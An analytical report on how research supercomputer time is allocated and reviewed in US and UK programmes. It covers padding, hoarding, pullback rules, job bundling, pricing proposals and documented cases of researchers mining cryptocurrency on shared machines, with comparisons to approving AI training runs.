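INCITE assigned three reviewers to each of its 142 proposals for 2026, which required 426 written peer reviews. The 109 reviewers had about four proposals each on average.

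INCITE doesn't say how long reviewers spend on each proposal. If reading a proposal carefully and writing a report took four hours, the reviewers would spend about 1,700 hours altogether, or 16 hours each. Two working days per reviewer can't explain a 20-week review, so most of that time presumably goes on recruiting reviewers, checking conflicts of interest, holding panel meetings, completing the technical assessments and fitting the awards to the computing time available.

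The estimate leaves out a lot of work:

- The two centres' technical assessments add at least 284 reviews.
- Panel members also have to discuss proposals they weren't assigned.
- A separate panel for data and AI reviews some proposals as well.
- The awards committee and DOE then have to consider the results.

Renewals may take less time than new proposals, which would bring the total down a little.

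Applicants probably do much more work than reviewers. If each of the 142 teams spent 80 hours on its proposal, the total would be 11,360 hours, almost seven times the estimate for peer review. Eighty hours is a guess, but it seems modest for a 15-page narrative with benchmarks on up to thousands of nodes. The 67 unsuccessful teams would have spent 5,360 of those hours, although some could reuse the material elsewhere.

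ACCESS asks more of each reviewer. When recruiting its review committee in 2022, it told volunteers to expect up to ten requests in each of the two annual rounds, plus about six hours for each meeting. At four hours per request, the heaviest load would be 92 hours a year, including meetings. Members serve for about three years and can renew once. ACCESS offers an honorarium, partly so that people from a wider range of institutions can afford to take part.

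These figures suggest that the public programmes are slow because they collect proposals into batches, not because reading them takes long. They need batches because reviewers have to compare proposals before anyone can divide a fixed supply of computer time. INCITE can't award 700,000 node-hours to the first good project in June without knowing what else will arrive. If an AI company's approvers were asking only whether one training run was acceptable, they wouldn't need to wait for rival proposals, and a review that required two days of reading might be finished in two days.

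### Why ACCESS replaced XSEDE

When the National Science Foundation replaced XSEDE with ACCESS in 2022, it wanted to broadly change how it provided, supported and governed research computing. Boerner and colleagues, who helped to lead ACCESS, describe the aim for allocations as an "efficient, scalable, and simplified request and review framework". They wanted it to work for researchers at small institutions and in fields that had made little use of supercomputers, as well as for established groups.

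ACCESS simplified the application process mainly by sparing many smaller projects the full yearly proposal that XSEDE had required. Its Discover projects, for example, were meant to let many researchers get enough computing time for their funded work with "a minimum amount of effort". A shorter application saves the applicant time, and the panel doesn't have to review the request.

ACCESS changed much less for the largest users. It told researchers in 2022 that the review of Maximize requests would be similar to XSEDE's process for large allocations. The panel now meets twice a year instead of four times, so applicants wait longer for the next deadline. By the estimate in the table, the average wait for a large award grew from about four months to five, even though the time between deadline and start fell by 18 days. A group that just misses a deadline may now wait about eight months, compared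 with five and a half under XSEDE.

This seems a reasonable trade if the reform let many small projects start within weeks while only a few large ones waited longer. That is harder to establish, because Boerner and colleagues set out the programme's aims but don't compare the numbers of requests, users or days under review before and after the change. A rise in users alone wouldn't show that the reform had this effect, since new machines and growing demand for AI could have brought in more people under the old rules.

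The handover from XSEDE to ACCESS was cautious. ACCESS honoured every XSEDE award until it expired and held an extra "bridge" review under the old rules so that projects ending in December 2022 wouldn't lose access. Researchers who already had enough computing time could ignore the change for months.

### Discretionary time and weekly exemptions

The quickest way onto a leadership machine is usually Director's Discretionary time, which has no annual deadline. INCITE advises teams that want discretionary time for benchmarks to apply at least two months before the INCITE deadline, which suggests that getting access and doing some useful work takes roughly that long. For the 2027 round, that meant applying by mid-April 2026.

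Vetting can take up more of the total wait for discretionary projects than for INCITE projects. Discretionary projects don't have INCITE's 13-week gap for paperwork, so a 35-day screening may delay a team that only wants the machine for a week. Teams that already have accounts at the centre have a large advantage.

NERSC uses small first awards in a similar way in its 2026 call for AI projects. Accepted projects get up to 10,000 node-hours on the GPU nodes of its Perlmutter supercomputer, or 40,000 GPU-hours at four GPUs per node. Applicants don't need to be existing users. A project may get more time if it shows it can use it effectively. NERSC therefore postpones part of the decision until it has some evidence, so a new team doesn't have to predict everything in its proposal.

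Teams that already have an award can also ask for exceptions to the normal rules. At Oak Ridge, they email the help desk with an outline of what they need, and the Resource Utilization Council reviews these requests every week. OLCF gives several examples:

- a longer run time or higher priority for particular jobs
- a reservation, which sets aside a group of nodes at a specific date and time
- more disk space
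- permission to keep files that the system would normally delete.

A reservation could be very valuable to a team that has to analyse data while an experiment is running, because it removes the uncertainty of the queue. The council's weekly schedule also means a routine request needn't wait much more than a week for its first review. But the council only changes the conditions under which approved projects run, so a team without an approved project can't use it to get computing time.

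EuroHPC, the body that runs Europe's shared supercomputers, and the UK's AI Research Resource both answer small requests faster than large ones, as ACCESS does. When EuroHPC opened its AI Factories, which give companies and researchers computing and support for AI, it created a "playground" route for newcomers, a "fast lane" for more experienced users and a separate route for large projects. The AI Research Resource offers small, short awards outside its larger competitions.

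### Emergency access

Small awards don't help much when an urgent project is also very large. DOE has long recognised this. Its 2027 budget request, in *Advanced Scientific Computing Research*, still describes ALCC as a way to deal with national emergencies as well as the department's own priorities.

An annual competition is poorly suited to emergencies. If a crisis began in August, a project that followed the normal calendar would wait until the following July. To start sooner, it would need an award from DOE outside that calendar or discretionary time from a centre's director. A reservation or higher priority could then get its jobs running quickly.

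The best-known test of emergency access was the COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium, which the White House announced in March 2020. Federal agencies, national laboratories, universities and technology companies offered time on their machines, and researchers applied through XSEDE's website instead of approaching each centre. Experts from the member organisations reviewed proposals as they arrived and matched the successful ones to suitable machines. The consortium supported more than 100 projects.

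It combined a single place to apply, continuous review and a large pool of machines, and experts still judged the science. This is good evidence that a programme can abandon its annual calendar and still review proposals. But the circumstances were unusually favourable. All the proposals concerned one problem, the members had volunteered computing time, and many scientists were willing to put other work aside to review them. A permanent service would have to pay for reviewers to be available, and might have to keep some machines idle for emergencies or interrupt other projects when one arose.

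### The Genesis Mission

The Genesis Mission, a DOE programme to speed up science with AI, began with an executive order in November 2025. Glenn Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist, quotes the order's plan for a platform that includes the national laboratories' supercomputers and can support "large-scale model training". So far, the programme has added a new way to get access to DOE's computing resources without replacing the old ones.

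INCITE's share of Frontier and Aurora is unchanged for 2027, and DOE's budget request for 2027 supports "competitive allocation" of both machines. Under the same request, a separate DOE office, AIQ, is responsible for the Genesis supercomputing partnerships and works with the existing centres. The partnerships' machines include Lux, built with AMD, and Equinox and Solstice, built with Oracle and Nvidia, according to the Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission Has Launched!* (2026). The biggest change may therefore be that some new machines never enter the INCITE competition.

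Genesis also reverses the usual order of decisions by awarding money before computing time. INCITE gives teams computing time but no money. The Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission* (2026), a presentation for applicants, said that funding awards wouldn't include computing time, which a "subsequent distinct process" would allocate. Applicants had to list the computing they would need, but only so that DOE could assess their resources and plan ahead. DOE expected demand for computing time to exceed supply.

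DOE made the funding decisions fairly quickly. Applications for the smaller Phase I awards closed on 28 April 2026, and DOE announced the first winners in July. It had received thousands of applications and chose 278 teams across both phases, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform* (2026). The larger Phase II awards took longer. Applications closed on 19 May, and DOE announced the last 12 awards on 8 October, though it had expected to finish by mid-September. Those teams waited 142 days, about as long as INCITE applicants wait for a decision. By then the programme had 297 projects, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026).

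A Phase I project lasts nine months, and DOE decides after about six whether it can move to Phase II. INCITE is far too slow for this schedule. Its deadline for 2027 computing time passed in June, before the Phase I teams knew they had won. On the present calendar, a team that applied in June 2027 would get no computing time until February 2028, after its Phase I project had ended.

Phase I teams instead begin with the American Science Cloud, the part of the Genesis platform that connects DOE's computing and data. The American Science Cloud's *Getting Started* says the PI completes a questionnaire about the project's needs. If DOE approves an exploratory project, the PI requests an account, sets up the project and approves each member. The team then gets access to the Model Access Gateway, a service for using advanced AI models. This may be enough for some teams, but it doesn't replace node-hours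 for training a model.

The new platform could shorten the wait for accounts. Its single sign-on accepts credentials from several DOE laboratories and centres, so a researcher with an Oak Ridge account doesn't need to create another one. In March 2026, experts from across DOE were still working on a plan for cybersecurity and vetting users. If the centres accept one another's checks, a researcher who moves between machines might avoid weeks of repeated screening.

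Genesis could also make existing shortages worse. DOE says applicants for ALCC's 2025–2026 awards asked for five times the available time, and requests at NERSC are three to ten times capacity each year. If all 297 Genesis projects asked for 20,000 node-hours on Frontier, a typical discretionary award, they would need 5.9 million in total. That is roughly 70% of the director's share of the machine, even if Frontier ran without interruption all year. Many teams will need less or use other machines, but DOE will still have to find time for them.

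### Whether fast routes escape scrutiny

One objection to all these routes is that they let people avoid careful review. A team that might struggle to convince an INCITE panel can instead ask for discretionary time, which involves a shorter application and fewer reviewers. Urgency can also make reviewers reluctant to ask awkward questions, especially if they think a delay could lead to deaths.

The usual reply is that quick awards are small and short, and that somebody will look at the work before the team gets more compute. This is convincing when the main danger is waste. If a 20,000 node-hour project on Frontier achieves nothing, the centre has lost less than 3% of the node-hours in a median INCITE award. Without results, the team will also have trouble winning a larger award.

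The reply is much weaker for a dangerous AI project. An award of 20,000 node-hours on Frontier provides 80,000 accelerator-hours, which is enough to adapt many existing models. A team could use the whole award in two jobs on 1,024 nodes, taking less than 20 hours. Oak Ridge's quarterly progress report would arrive long after the model was finished, and any INCITE review would come later still. A short project can also be harder to supervise because there is less time to notice a problem.

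The reply doesn't cover emergency projects, which may be both fast-tracked and very large, so the safeguard has to be the review itself. The COVID-19 consortium kept its expert reviewers and saved time by considering proposals as they arrived. A centre that waived review would save a little more time but lose the check entirely.

When the weekly council at Oak Ridge reviews a request for an exemption, such as a longer run or a reserved block of nodes, its members may reasonably assume that an earlier committee has already approved the work. That committee approved a year of research and may never have considered this particular job. An exemption would count as scrutiny of a training run only if the council knew what the run was for and had the authority to refuse it on those grounds.

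## Padding, hoarding and hurried spending of allocations

A team can waste computing time without breaking any rule. It can pad its request because it expects the committee to cut the amount. It can hoard its award, leaving the time unused for months while other projects run short. It can also run jobs it barely values to avoid losing hours that are about to expire.

Padding, hoarding and hurried spending can all make sense for a team, because an academic project usually pays nothing for its allocation, can't sell it, and normally loses whatever remains at the end. It is harder to know how often teams do these things, because usage records show the hours used but not the team's motives. Scientists and centres have described some of these behaviours directly, but others are only inferred from the incentives.

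### Padded requests

Chen, Poon and colleagues (2015), in *Considering Time in Designing Large-Scale Systems for Scientific Computing*, interviewed 15 people who used, supported or ran the machines at NERSC. One scientist's project had asked for 62 million hours and received 50 million. The scientist concluded that "we should have asked for 75 million hours", because the project really did need 62 million. NERSC had granted about 81% of the request, and at that rate a request for 75 million would have yielded about 60 million.

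This shows that at least one scientist saw the advantage of padding, but it doesn't show that anyone had padded a proposal. There seems to be no public count of padded requests, and padding would be hard to count because the requesting team usually knows far more than anyone else about what it needs.

Padding is also self-defeating if everyone does it. Suppose a centre can supply 80% of what its projects need and grants every team the same share of its request. If every team asks for 25% more than it needs, the centre can grant only 64% of each request, and each team still gets 80% of what it needs. A team that asked only for what it needed would get 64% of it. Padding could therefore make the published oversubscription figures overstate the real shortage, though nobody knows by how much.

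INCITE's milestone table and benchmarks make padding harder. A team can still exaggerate the number of simulations it needs, but it has to invent a scientific reason for each one.

Other centres add simple numerical checks. NERSC's application form displays an alert if a project asks for more than 10% of the pool its DOE programme distributes. LCRC, a smaller computing centre at Argonne, limits the total that one PI can request across all projects. Its *Fiscal Year 2026 Allocations & Renewals* (2025) sets the limit at 35,000 node-hours a quarter on each of two clusters and 500 on a third. A cap like this limits how much one person can gain from padding, but it can't show whether a request is padded.

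Teams also have less reason to pad their requests when they trust the centre to give more time later to projects that use their awards. Another scientist in Chen and colleagues' study asked for 15 million hours, received 12 million and ended the year with a quota of 15 million, because NERSC kept raising the quota as the project approached it.

### Padded run times

The evidence of padding is much better for individual jobs. The scheduler kills any job that exceeds its stated run time, so users have a reason to request extra time. One scientist told Chen and colleagues about requesting an hour for some simulations that usually took about 20 minutes but had sometimes taken 45. An earlier analysis of NERSC's workload, which they cite, found that 60% of jobs needed only half the time requested.

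Padding a run-time request is more a precaution than a form of cheating. Where a centre charges only for the time a job actually takes, the usual drawback of padding is a longer wait, and the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility (ALCF) advises users to state run times as accurately as they can.

Zachariadis, Sayed and colleagues (2026), in *FAIR-Compute*, found the same habit in the United Kingdom. They interviewed seven organisations that run or fund research computing and surveyed ten people, mostly staff who support users. The respondents described systematic overestimates of run time. The survey sample is very small, but the answers agree with the NERSC data.

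### How much time goes unused

NERSC's *Allocation Reductions* gives counts of the projects that were on pace to use at least 90% of their initial 2024 GPU award by the end of the year and those that had already used that much.

| Date in 2024 | On pace to use at least 90% | Already used at least 90% | Remaining projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 April | 27.0% | 7.3% | 65.7% |
| 1 July | 36.3% | 14.1% | 49.6% |
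| 1 October | 39.7% | 23.9% | 36.4% |

The last column is calculated with the other two as separate groups, as NERSC describes them. If they are separate, more than a third of projects were behind on 1 October, while nearly a quarter had used almost all of their awards with more than three months left. Many of the projects that were behind in April had caught up by October. Either hoarding or a slow start for ordinary reasons would produce this pattern.

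Near the end of the first quarter, NERSC (2024) told principal investigators that more than half of all projects had used less than 8% of their allocation, and that more than 20% had used none of it.

*A Workload Analysis of NSF's Innovative HPC Resources Using XDMoD* (Simakov, White and colleagues, 2018) found that researchers left only about 10% of their allocated time on the National Science Foundation's machines unused between July 2011 and September 2017. Its detailed statistics cover 13,226 allocations awarded up to the end of 2016.

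| Allocations, by size | Never used | Share of time used |
|---|---|---|
| Largest 1% | 0 of 133 | 97% |
| Largest 25% | 594 of 3,525 | 91% |
| Smallest 25% | 1,923 of 3,512 | 39% |
| All | 4,688 of 13,226 | 89% |

More than half of the 4,688 untouched allocations belonged to Campus Champions, local staff who help researchers at their own institutions. These awards were open-ended, so low use is unsurprising. The study also counted a project with access to three machines as three allocations, so a team that did all its work on one machine would add two untouched allocations to the total.

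Small awards account for little of the unused time. The smallest quarter of awards left about 30 million units unused, most of them core-hours, while the largest quarter left about 660 million. A centre that wants to recover time should therefore concentrate on large projects, even though they use a much higher share of their awards. Average usage also hides some unused time because it includes projects that overspent. One project exceeded its award by more than 2,000%, which raised the average for the social sciences to 248%.

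More recent reports give usage figures for whole machines. OLCF reported that in 2024 it delivered all the hours it had committed to INCITE, ALCC and its discretionary programme. Argonne's Polaris also had high utilisation that year. Projects could still have hoarded hours on these machines, because a centre can keep its machine full by giving one project's unused hours to another or by letting some projects exceed their allocations. No comparable public study of unused time in individual ACCESS projects seems to have appeared since the programme began in 2022.

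### Why projects fall behind

A project may fall behind because a postdoc arrives late or a program doesn't run properly on the new machine. One scientist told Chen and colleagues that the number of simulations in a year depended less on the supercomputer than on the time left for analysis after managing the runs. Others said that Python jobs on thousands of nodes could spend an hour starting up. A team may sensibly wait until someone fixes a problem like that.

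A project may also use less time than it was awarded because it has become more efficient. In December 2025, Alex Austregesilo (2025), who leads a nuclear physics project at NERSC, told colleagues that the project had used 86,000 of its 200,000 awarded hours. The team had improved its software and settings early in the year, so processing two full years of data took far fewer hours than planned.

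NERSC gave the project 50,000 node-hours for 2026, much less than it had asked for. Austregesilo assumed that the low usage was part of the reason, though NERSC's award letter gave no explanation. Even if that guess is wrong, a team that thinks saving 114,000 hours will lead to a smaller award has less reason to improve its code. The smaller award may still have been the right decision, since Austregesilo expected it to be nearly enough for the 2025 data and thought the project could apply for more.

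### How centres take time back

When a project uses its hours slowly, centres take some back and give them to projects that are ready to use them, a practice called pullback. NERSC says this also shortens queues later in the year.

Oak Ridge and Argonne use the same thresholds for INCITE projects, according to OLCF and ALCF's *Pullback Policy*. ASCR's *Allocation Reduction Information* sets out a separate rule for ALCC, which DOE introduced in the 2026 allocation year.

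| Programme and date | Share of award used | Share of unused balance removed |
|---|---|---|
| INCITE, 1 May | Less than 10% | Up to 30% |
| | 10% to less than 15% | Up to 15% |
| INCITE, 1 September | Less than 10% | Up to 75% |
| | 10% to less than 33% | Up to 50% |
| | 33% to less than 50% | Up to 33% |
| ALCC, 1 November 2026 | Less than 10% | 25% |
| | 10% to 25% | 15% |
| ALCC, 1 March 2027 | Less than 25% | 50% |
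| | 25% to 50% | 25% |

These thresholds are lenient, so pullback catches very slow projects but misses a good deal of padding. A project that has used 15% of its award by 1 May, a third of the way through the calendar year, is safe. A team that received a third more than it needed could also avoid pullback. If it needs 750,000 node-hours, has 1 million and works at a steady pace, it will have used 500,000, half its award, by 1 September.

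Because INCITE's 2027 awards start in February, projects will have only three months to reach 15% unless the centres move the first date.

The INCITE figures are maximums. ALCF decides each case in discussion with the PI, so a team with a convincing plan for the summer might lose nothing. The ALCC rule is closer to automatic. Two weeks before each date, DOE reminds PIs and tells them how much they have used. PIs can ask for an exemption until one week before the date. ALCF's page still lists an older ALCC rule, under which projects had to use half their award within seven months.

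### A reason to waste 10,000 node-hours

Suppose an INCITE project has an award of 1,000,000 node-hours and has used 140,000 by 1 May. That is 14%, so the centre can remove up to 15% of the remaining 860,000:

0.15 × 860,000 = 129,000 node-hours

If the team had used another 10,000 node-hours, it would have reached 15% and lost nothing. A single ten-hour job on 1,000 nodes would have been enough. Even if the job had produced nothing of value, the team would have had 850,000 node-hours left instead of 731,000.

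The incentive comes from the sudden jump in possible losses when a project has used less than 15% of its allocation. There is another jump at 10%. A project with a million node-hours could lose about 270,000 if it has used 99,000, but at most 135,000 if it has used 100,000. On 1 September, the same project could lose about 168,000 if it has used 49% of its allocation, but nothing if it has used 50%.

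The centres' discretion makes the gain less certain. A PI at 14% can explain the delay and may keep the whole award, which wastes less time than running a pointless job. But a team that crosses the threshold doesn't have to explain anything. DOE's two-week reminder to ALCC projects likewise gives a PI time either to request an exemption or to use more hours quickly.

No public study seems to have checked whether teams respond in this way. The centres could check their own records. If many projects ran extra work to escape pullback, unusually many would be just above 15% on 1 May and unusually few just below it. Staff would still have to look at the jobs to know whether they were worthless or only run earlier than planned.

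### Comparing use with a project's own plan

NERSC avoids the sudden steps. Applicants estimate how much of their award they will use each quarter, and under the 2024 formula NERSC compared this plan with what they actually used:

hours removed = 0.5 × (planned use − actual use)

In NERSC's example, a project with 10,000 node-hours plans to use 2,500 in the first quarter but uses only 1,000. It loses half of the 1,500 node-hour shortfall, or 750 node-hours.

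Under this formula, wasting time uses up more of the allocation than it protects, at least within a single round. Running another 100 node-hours of worthless work would reduce the team's pullback by only 50. The INCITE project in the earlier example, by contrast, could use 10,000 to protect 129,000.

NERSC made three rounds of cuts to projects' allocations in 2024, treating CPU and GPU time separately. It accepted requests for exemptions in April but didn't expect to allow any in July or October. Under its current rules, a project can't lose time in its first 60 days. The hours that are cut go back to the DOE programme that awarded them, and a PI who loses time can ask the programme's manager for more.

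NLR, formerly the National Renewable Energy Laboratory, also uses quarterly plans but keeps the steps. Its *Resource Allocation Reductions* compares two projects with 100,000 units each. "Renewables" planned to use 25,000 every quarter. "Efficiency" planned to use 10,000 in the first quarter, while it developed its program, and 30,000 in each of the others. The two projects then used identical amounts.

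| End of quarter | Used so far | "Renewables": share of plan | "Efficiency": share of plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 9,000 | 36% | 90% |
| Second | 29,000 | 58% | 72.5% |
| Third | 54,000 | 72% | 77% |

NLR makes no reduction above 70%, so "Efficiency" keeps everything and enters the last quarter with 46,000 units. "Renewables" loses 55% of its first-quarter plan, or 13,750 units. It loses nothing more in the second quarter, because the cumulative reduction due by then is only 10,000, but NLR doesn't give back the difference. It enters the last quarter with 32,250. (NLR's page gives 33,500, because it uses 12,500 instead of 13,750 partway through the calculation.)

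A plan-based rule is fairer to a team that needs a few months to prepare its code, and it gives the centre a better forecast of demand. But it also gives a PI who wants to keep hours in reserve a reason to claim that most of the work will happen late in the year. NERSC will work with users and DOE managers if the combined plans put too much work in one quarter. That protects the machine from a rush, but it wouldn't reveal a single project's dishonest plan.

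Pullback, or taking back unused allocations, would be a strange addition to an AI company's safety approvals. If a team has permission for a large training run and hasn't started, the company shouldn't give it a reason to hurry. The permission could instead expire on a fixed date, and the team could reapply without losing anything else.

### The rush before time expires

The hoarding that helped persuade Argonne to allow overburn also led to a rush at the end of the year, because INCITE and ALCC awards were "use or lose". Allcock and colleagues report that the rush made waits on Mira significantly longer.

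This is good evidence about when teams used their allocations, because it comes from the people who ran the machine, but it doesn't show that the late jobs were worthless. A simulation that a team postponed from May to December may be just as useful.

Allocations that expire give teams an incentive to run low-value work. A team with 50,000 node-hours left on the last day it can use them might repeat a calculation to make the error slightly smaller. Other projects' jobs then wait longer. If nobody else wants the machine, the extra calculation does little harm beyond the electricity it uses.

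DiRAC, the UK service for theoretical physics and astronomy, makes its credits expire every quarter. According to Zachariadis and colleagues, it also considers a project's past use when setting priority, and reviews small projects that use less than 50% of their time and large ones that use less than 80%. Quarterly expiry should leave less time to hoard credits and replace one big rush to spend them with four smaller ones. But it is harder on teams whose work comes in bursts, and it could encourage hurried spending every quarter. Zachariadis and colleagues don't report whether either problem has occurred.

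### Jobs made larger to gain priority

Priority for capability jobs gives users a reason to make their jobs bigger. On Frontier, a team whose simulation works best on 1,800 nodes could request 1,882 to get the four-day waiting credit, using less than 5% more node-hours for the same run time.

The best evidence that users respond to such rules comes from physicists who calculate the behaviour of quarks. They have thousands of tasks that each need only 8 or 32 nodes. In 2017, NERSC gave a 40% discount to jobs that used more than 683 nodes of its Edison machine. Oak Ridge moved jobs that used more than 3,750 nodes of its Titan machine through the queue faster. *METAQ* (Berkowitz, 2017) describes software that bundles small tasks into one large job so that users can benefit from these rules.

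Simple bundling is wasteful because the tasks finish at different times and the scheduler keeps all the nodes reserved until the last task ends. Berkowitz found that nodes were often idle about 25% of the time. METAQ reduced this idle time to about 5% by starting new tasks on nodes as they became free.

NERSC's 40% discount was large enough that projects could save node-hours even when their jobs wasted machine time. NERSC charged a project 600 node-hours for a job that reserved 1,000. If 25% of the reserved time was idle, the project got 750 useful node-hours and was charged 0.8 node-hours for each, instead of 1. It would have broken even with 40% idle. With METAQ, which cut idle time to 5%, the charge fell to about 0.63.

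The physicists were open about this. Berkowitz, Jansen and colleagues (2017) wrote in *Job Management and Task Bundling* that bundles could "qualify for administrative incentives", and one of the team worked at Oak Ridge's own computing centre. While running very large bundles, the team overloaded the nodes that start jobs on Titan and crashed the whole machine. Oak Ridge then limited the number of processes a job could run at once.

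METAQ also lets a user submit a large job, build up priority and decide later which tasks to put in it. This saves physicists a lot of time. It would be a problem at an AI company that approved jobs by size and owner, because the approvers could agree to a job before anyone had chosen what it would run.

Particle physicists have complained of similar pressure. Their work consists of many small, independent calculations, and NERSC allows single-node jobs. But according to the *US ATLAS and US CMS HPC and Cloud Blueprint* (2023), the scheduler ran these jobs so infrequently when the system was busy that users with a large allocation were in practice forced to submit many-node jobs. They seem to have done this more to use their allocation at all than to jump the queue.

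Studies of whole machines are less conclusive. *Application Failures and Machine Computational Efficiency* (2026) found that jobs on Frontier were strongly clustered by size and duration. Priority thresholds could cause this, but so could users' preference for round numbers or the needs of popular programs. The study doesn't attribute the clusters to priority rules.

*More for Less* (2025) compared Theta, an Argonne machine for large jobs, with Cori at NERSC, where 96% of jobs used fewer than 32 nodes. The study confirms that large jobs leave gaps in the schedule, which made Theta's utilisation lower and more variable than Cori's. The comparison can't show that Theta's users enlarged their jobs, because Theta had a minimum of 128 nodes and attracted different work.

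Users do bundle small tasks to get better terms, but nobody seems to have measured how often. Bundling also makes the centres' statistics less informative, because a bundle of a hundred small tasks counts toward Argonne's yearly minimum of capability work as much as one simulation that needs all the job's nodes. Allcock and colleagues call the design of scheduling rules an "arms race" with users.

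### Truthful requests and pricing

Economists would treat much of this as a problem of mechanism design, the study of rules under which people do best by telling the truth. Zachariadis and colleagues apply the idea to run times. In their model, a user chooses how much time to request so as to maximise the expected value of:

V − κW − h

V is the value of the finished job, W is the wait, κ is the value lost per hour of waiting, and h is any penalty for a bad estimate. Requesting more time makes the job more likely to finish, but can also increase the wait and the penalty.

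Suppose a job is worth 100 points to its user and has a 10% chance of needing six hours instead of four. Requesting four hours loses 10 points on average, because the scheduler may kill the job. If requesting six loses only 2 points, through an extra hour's wait, the user should request six. The centre could change that choice with an expected penalty of more than 8 points, but then one such job in ten would fail and need rerunning. The scheduler cannot distinguish honest uncertainty from deliberate padding, so a harsh penalty could waste more time than it saved.

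The team didn't test this penalty in its simulations, but it did compare several scheduling rules on an artificial, busy workload modelled on Anvil, a machine at Purdue University. Jobs waited 113 minutes on average under first come, first served, and 81 minutes under a simple rule that considered job size. The best schedule the team could find with full information about every job did about the same, at 84 minutes. Its average wait could be slightly longer because it minimised a different measure of delay. Perfectly truthful users might therefore improve the queue less than one would expect, at least on a machine like Anvil. The simulations didn't test whether committees give time to the right projects.

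A more radical approach is to replace some of the committee's decisions with prices. *A Distributed Economics-based Infrastructure for Utility Computing* proposed Superglue, a system that would send each job to the computing cluster with the lowest price. Users would pay only for the time they used, and cluster owners would earn money from otherwise idle machines.

Pricing works well against padding, hoarding and hurried spending. A team that paid for each hour would have little reason to request more than it needed, and if it could keep the money it saved, it would have no reason to rush to spend it in December. The team that improved its nuclear physics software would have saved the price of 114,000 hours instead of worrying about next year's award.

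Centres already make limited use of market mechanisms. Chen and colleagues describe how NERSC's users could get higher priority by spending twice the normal number of hours from their allocation. This probably indicates urgency better than asking every team whether its work is urgent, because a team has to give up hours it could use for other work. But it works only while the team has another use for those hours. If the award is about to expire, the team loses almost nothing by spending double, so hours that expire are a poor basis for a market.

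The main objection to real money is that it would favour researchers with large grants over those with better ideas. Governments pay for these machines partly to support work with no commercial value. A funder could give every group an equal budget, but a committee would again have to decide whether a climate model deserves more than a study of proteins. The people Zachariadis and colleagues consulted disagreed about what a fair system would reward. Some favoured scientific merit, while others wanted equal access, national priorities or shares in proportion to funding.

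Prices would be even less suitable for approving AI training runs. They can show how much a team wants computing time, but a team planning a dangerous model might be willing to pay more than anyone else.

Zachariadis and colleagues recommend trying out a system that prioritises work by its value. They also recommend routinely comparing the resources projects request with what they consume. They don't propose abolishing committees. They put better measurement first, because most centres record how long a job reserves its nodes but not how much useful work the nodes do. One director told them that the science a project produces is "poorly correlated" with the allocation it uses.

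## Using approved access for unapproved work

Padding and hoarding waste computing time, but the team is usually still doing the research that a committee approved. Misuse means running something outside that purpose. For example, a biologist might use time granted for protein research to mine cryptocurrency.

A job's efficiency doesn't show whether the work is legitimate, since a poorly written but legitimate simulation may leave most of its processors idle and cryptocurrency mining may keep them all busy. Rules from NERSC and OLCF treat inefficient use and unapproved use differently.

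| Conduct | Allowed? | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
| A job reserves 100 nodes but uses only one | Yes | NERSC charges the project for all 100 |
| A user runs a heavy computation on a login node | No | NERSC stops the program |
| A user does production work in the debug queue | No, even if the research is approved | NERSC suspends the account |
| A user runs work outside the approved project | No | OLCF disables the account, and the project may lose its allocation |

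Bitcoin mining is clearly out of scope, but the boundary is less clear when the unapproved work resembles the approved work. Suppose a team has an award to simulate one type of battery and decides to try another. OLCF's rule permits work "associated with and within the scope of the approved project", but doesn't define how much a project can change. A PI who isn't sure can ask.

### The written rules

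OLCF bans personal use of its machines, including advertising and selling. Users have "no expectation of privacy". The laboratory's contractor keeps the right to examine their files and activity for three years after their access ends, which helps if an investigation starts late.

Someone who misuses the machine may lose their account temporarily or permanently and face legal action. The project can also lose its allocation. That would punish colleagues who did nothing wrong, but it gives them a good reason to watch for misuse. OLCF requires both staff and users to report misuse, and colleagues may well be the first to notice a job that doesn't fit their project.

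These powers are broad, but a right to monitor everything doesn't mean that anyone is looking, and staff seldom examine individual jobs.

### The researcher who mined bitcoin

In March 2014, the National Science Foundation (NSF) Office of Inspector General reported that a researcher had mined bitcoin on NSF-funded supercomputers at two universities. The mining used more than $150,000 of computer time and produced bitcoin then worth $8,000 to $10,000. The researcher claimed to be testing the machines, but neither university had authorised any tests.

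The investigators had received reports of the abuse, but they didn't explain in their published account how the universities first noticed it. The researcher lost access to every NSF-funded supercomputer. NSF also suspended the researcher government-wide, which temporarily bars a person from federal awards.

Investigators then found too little evidence to establish criminal intent, according to NSF OIG's *OIG Semiannual Report September 2014* (2014). They recommended a three-year ban from federal awards and asked NSF to recover the cost of the mining and treat the bitcoin as income from the programme. NSF OIG's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2018) records that an auction of the bitcoin returned almost $820,000 to NSF. This was more than five times the $150,000 figure for the computer time, but only because the price of bitcoin had risen sharply. At its 2014 value, the bitcoin would have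 covered at most 7% of the cost.

This is the closest of the well-documented cases to the German scientist's unapproved training run. Intent is probably harder to prove against an approved user than against an intruder, because the user is allowed on the machine and can claim the work was a test. A researcher who trained an unapproved AI model could make a similar claim, and it would sound more plausible than it does for bitcoin mining.

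The cost would also be easy to miss on a large project, since $150,000 is only 5% of an INCITE award worth $3 million.

### Employees at Sarov and CSIRO

Two other cases involve people who worked for the organisation that owned the computers. In February 2018, a nuclear research institute in Sarov, a closed Russian city, announced that employees had tried to use its computing equipment to mine cryptocurrency. The institute didn't disclose when this happened or how many people were involved, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Busts Crypto Miners at Secret Nuclear Weapons Lab*.

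The institute keeps its supercomputers isolated from the internet. The engineers came under suspicion after one of the machines went online, and the case passed to Russia's security service, according to Nextgov's *Russian Nuclear Scientists Were Arrested for Using a Supercomputer to Mine Bitcoin* (2018).

Three employees mined bitcoin between May and September 2017, mostly at night and on computers nobody else was using. Courts later convicted all three. One received three years and three months in a penal colony, another a four-year suspended sentence, and the third a fine of about $7,000. The Moscow Times' *Russian Nuclear Scientist Jailed for Mining Bitcoins at Secret Lab* (2019) puts the damage at $17,700, citing court materials.

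A nuclear weapons laboratory presumably vets its staff much more strictly than a university computing centre does, but that didn't prevent the mining. The mining was also harder to notice because it used idle machines. If a miner takes nodes that other people want, somebody may complain about the queue, but nobody is waiting for a computer that sits idle at night.

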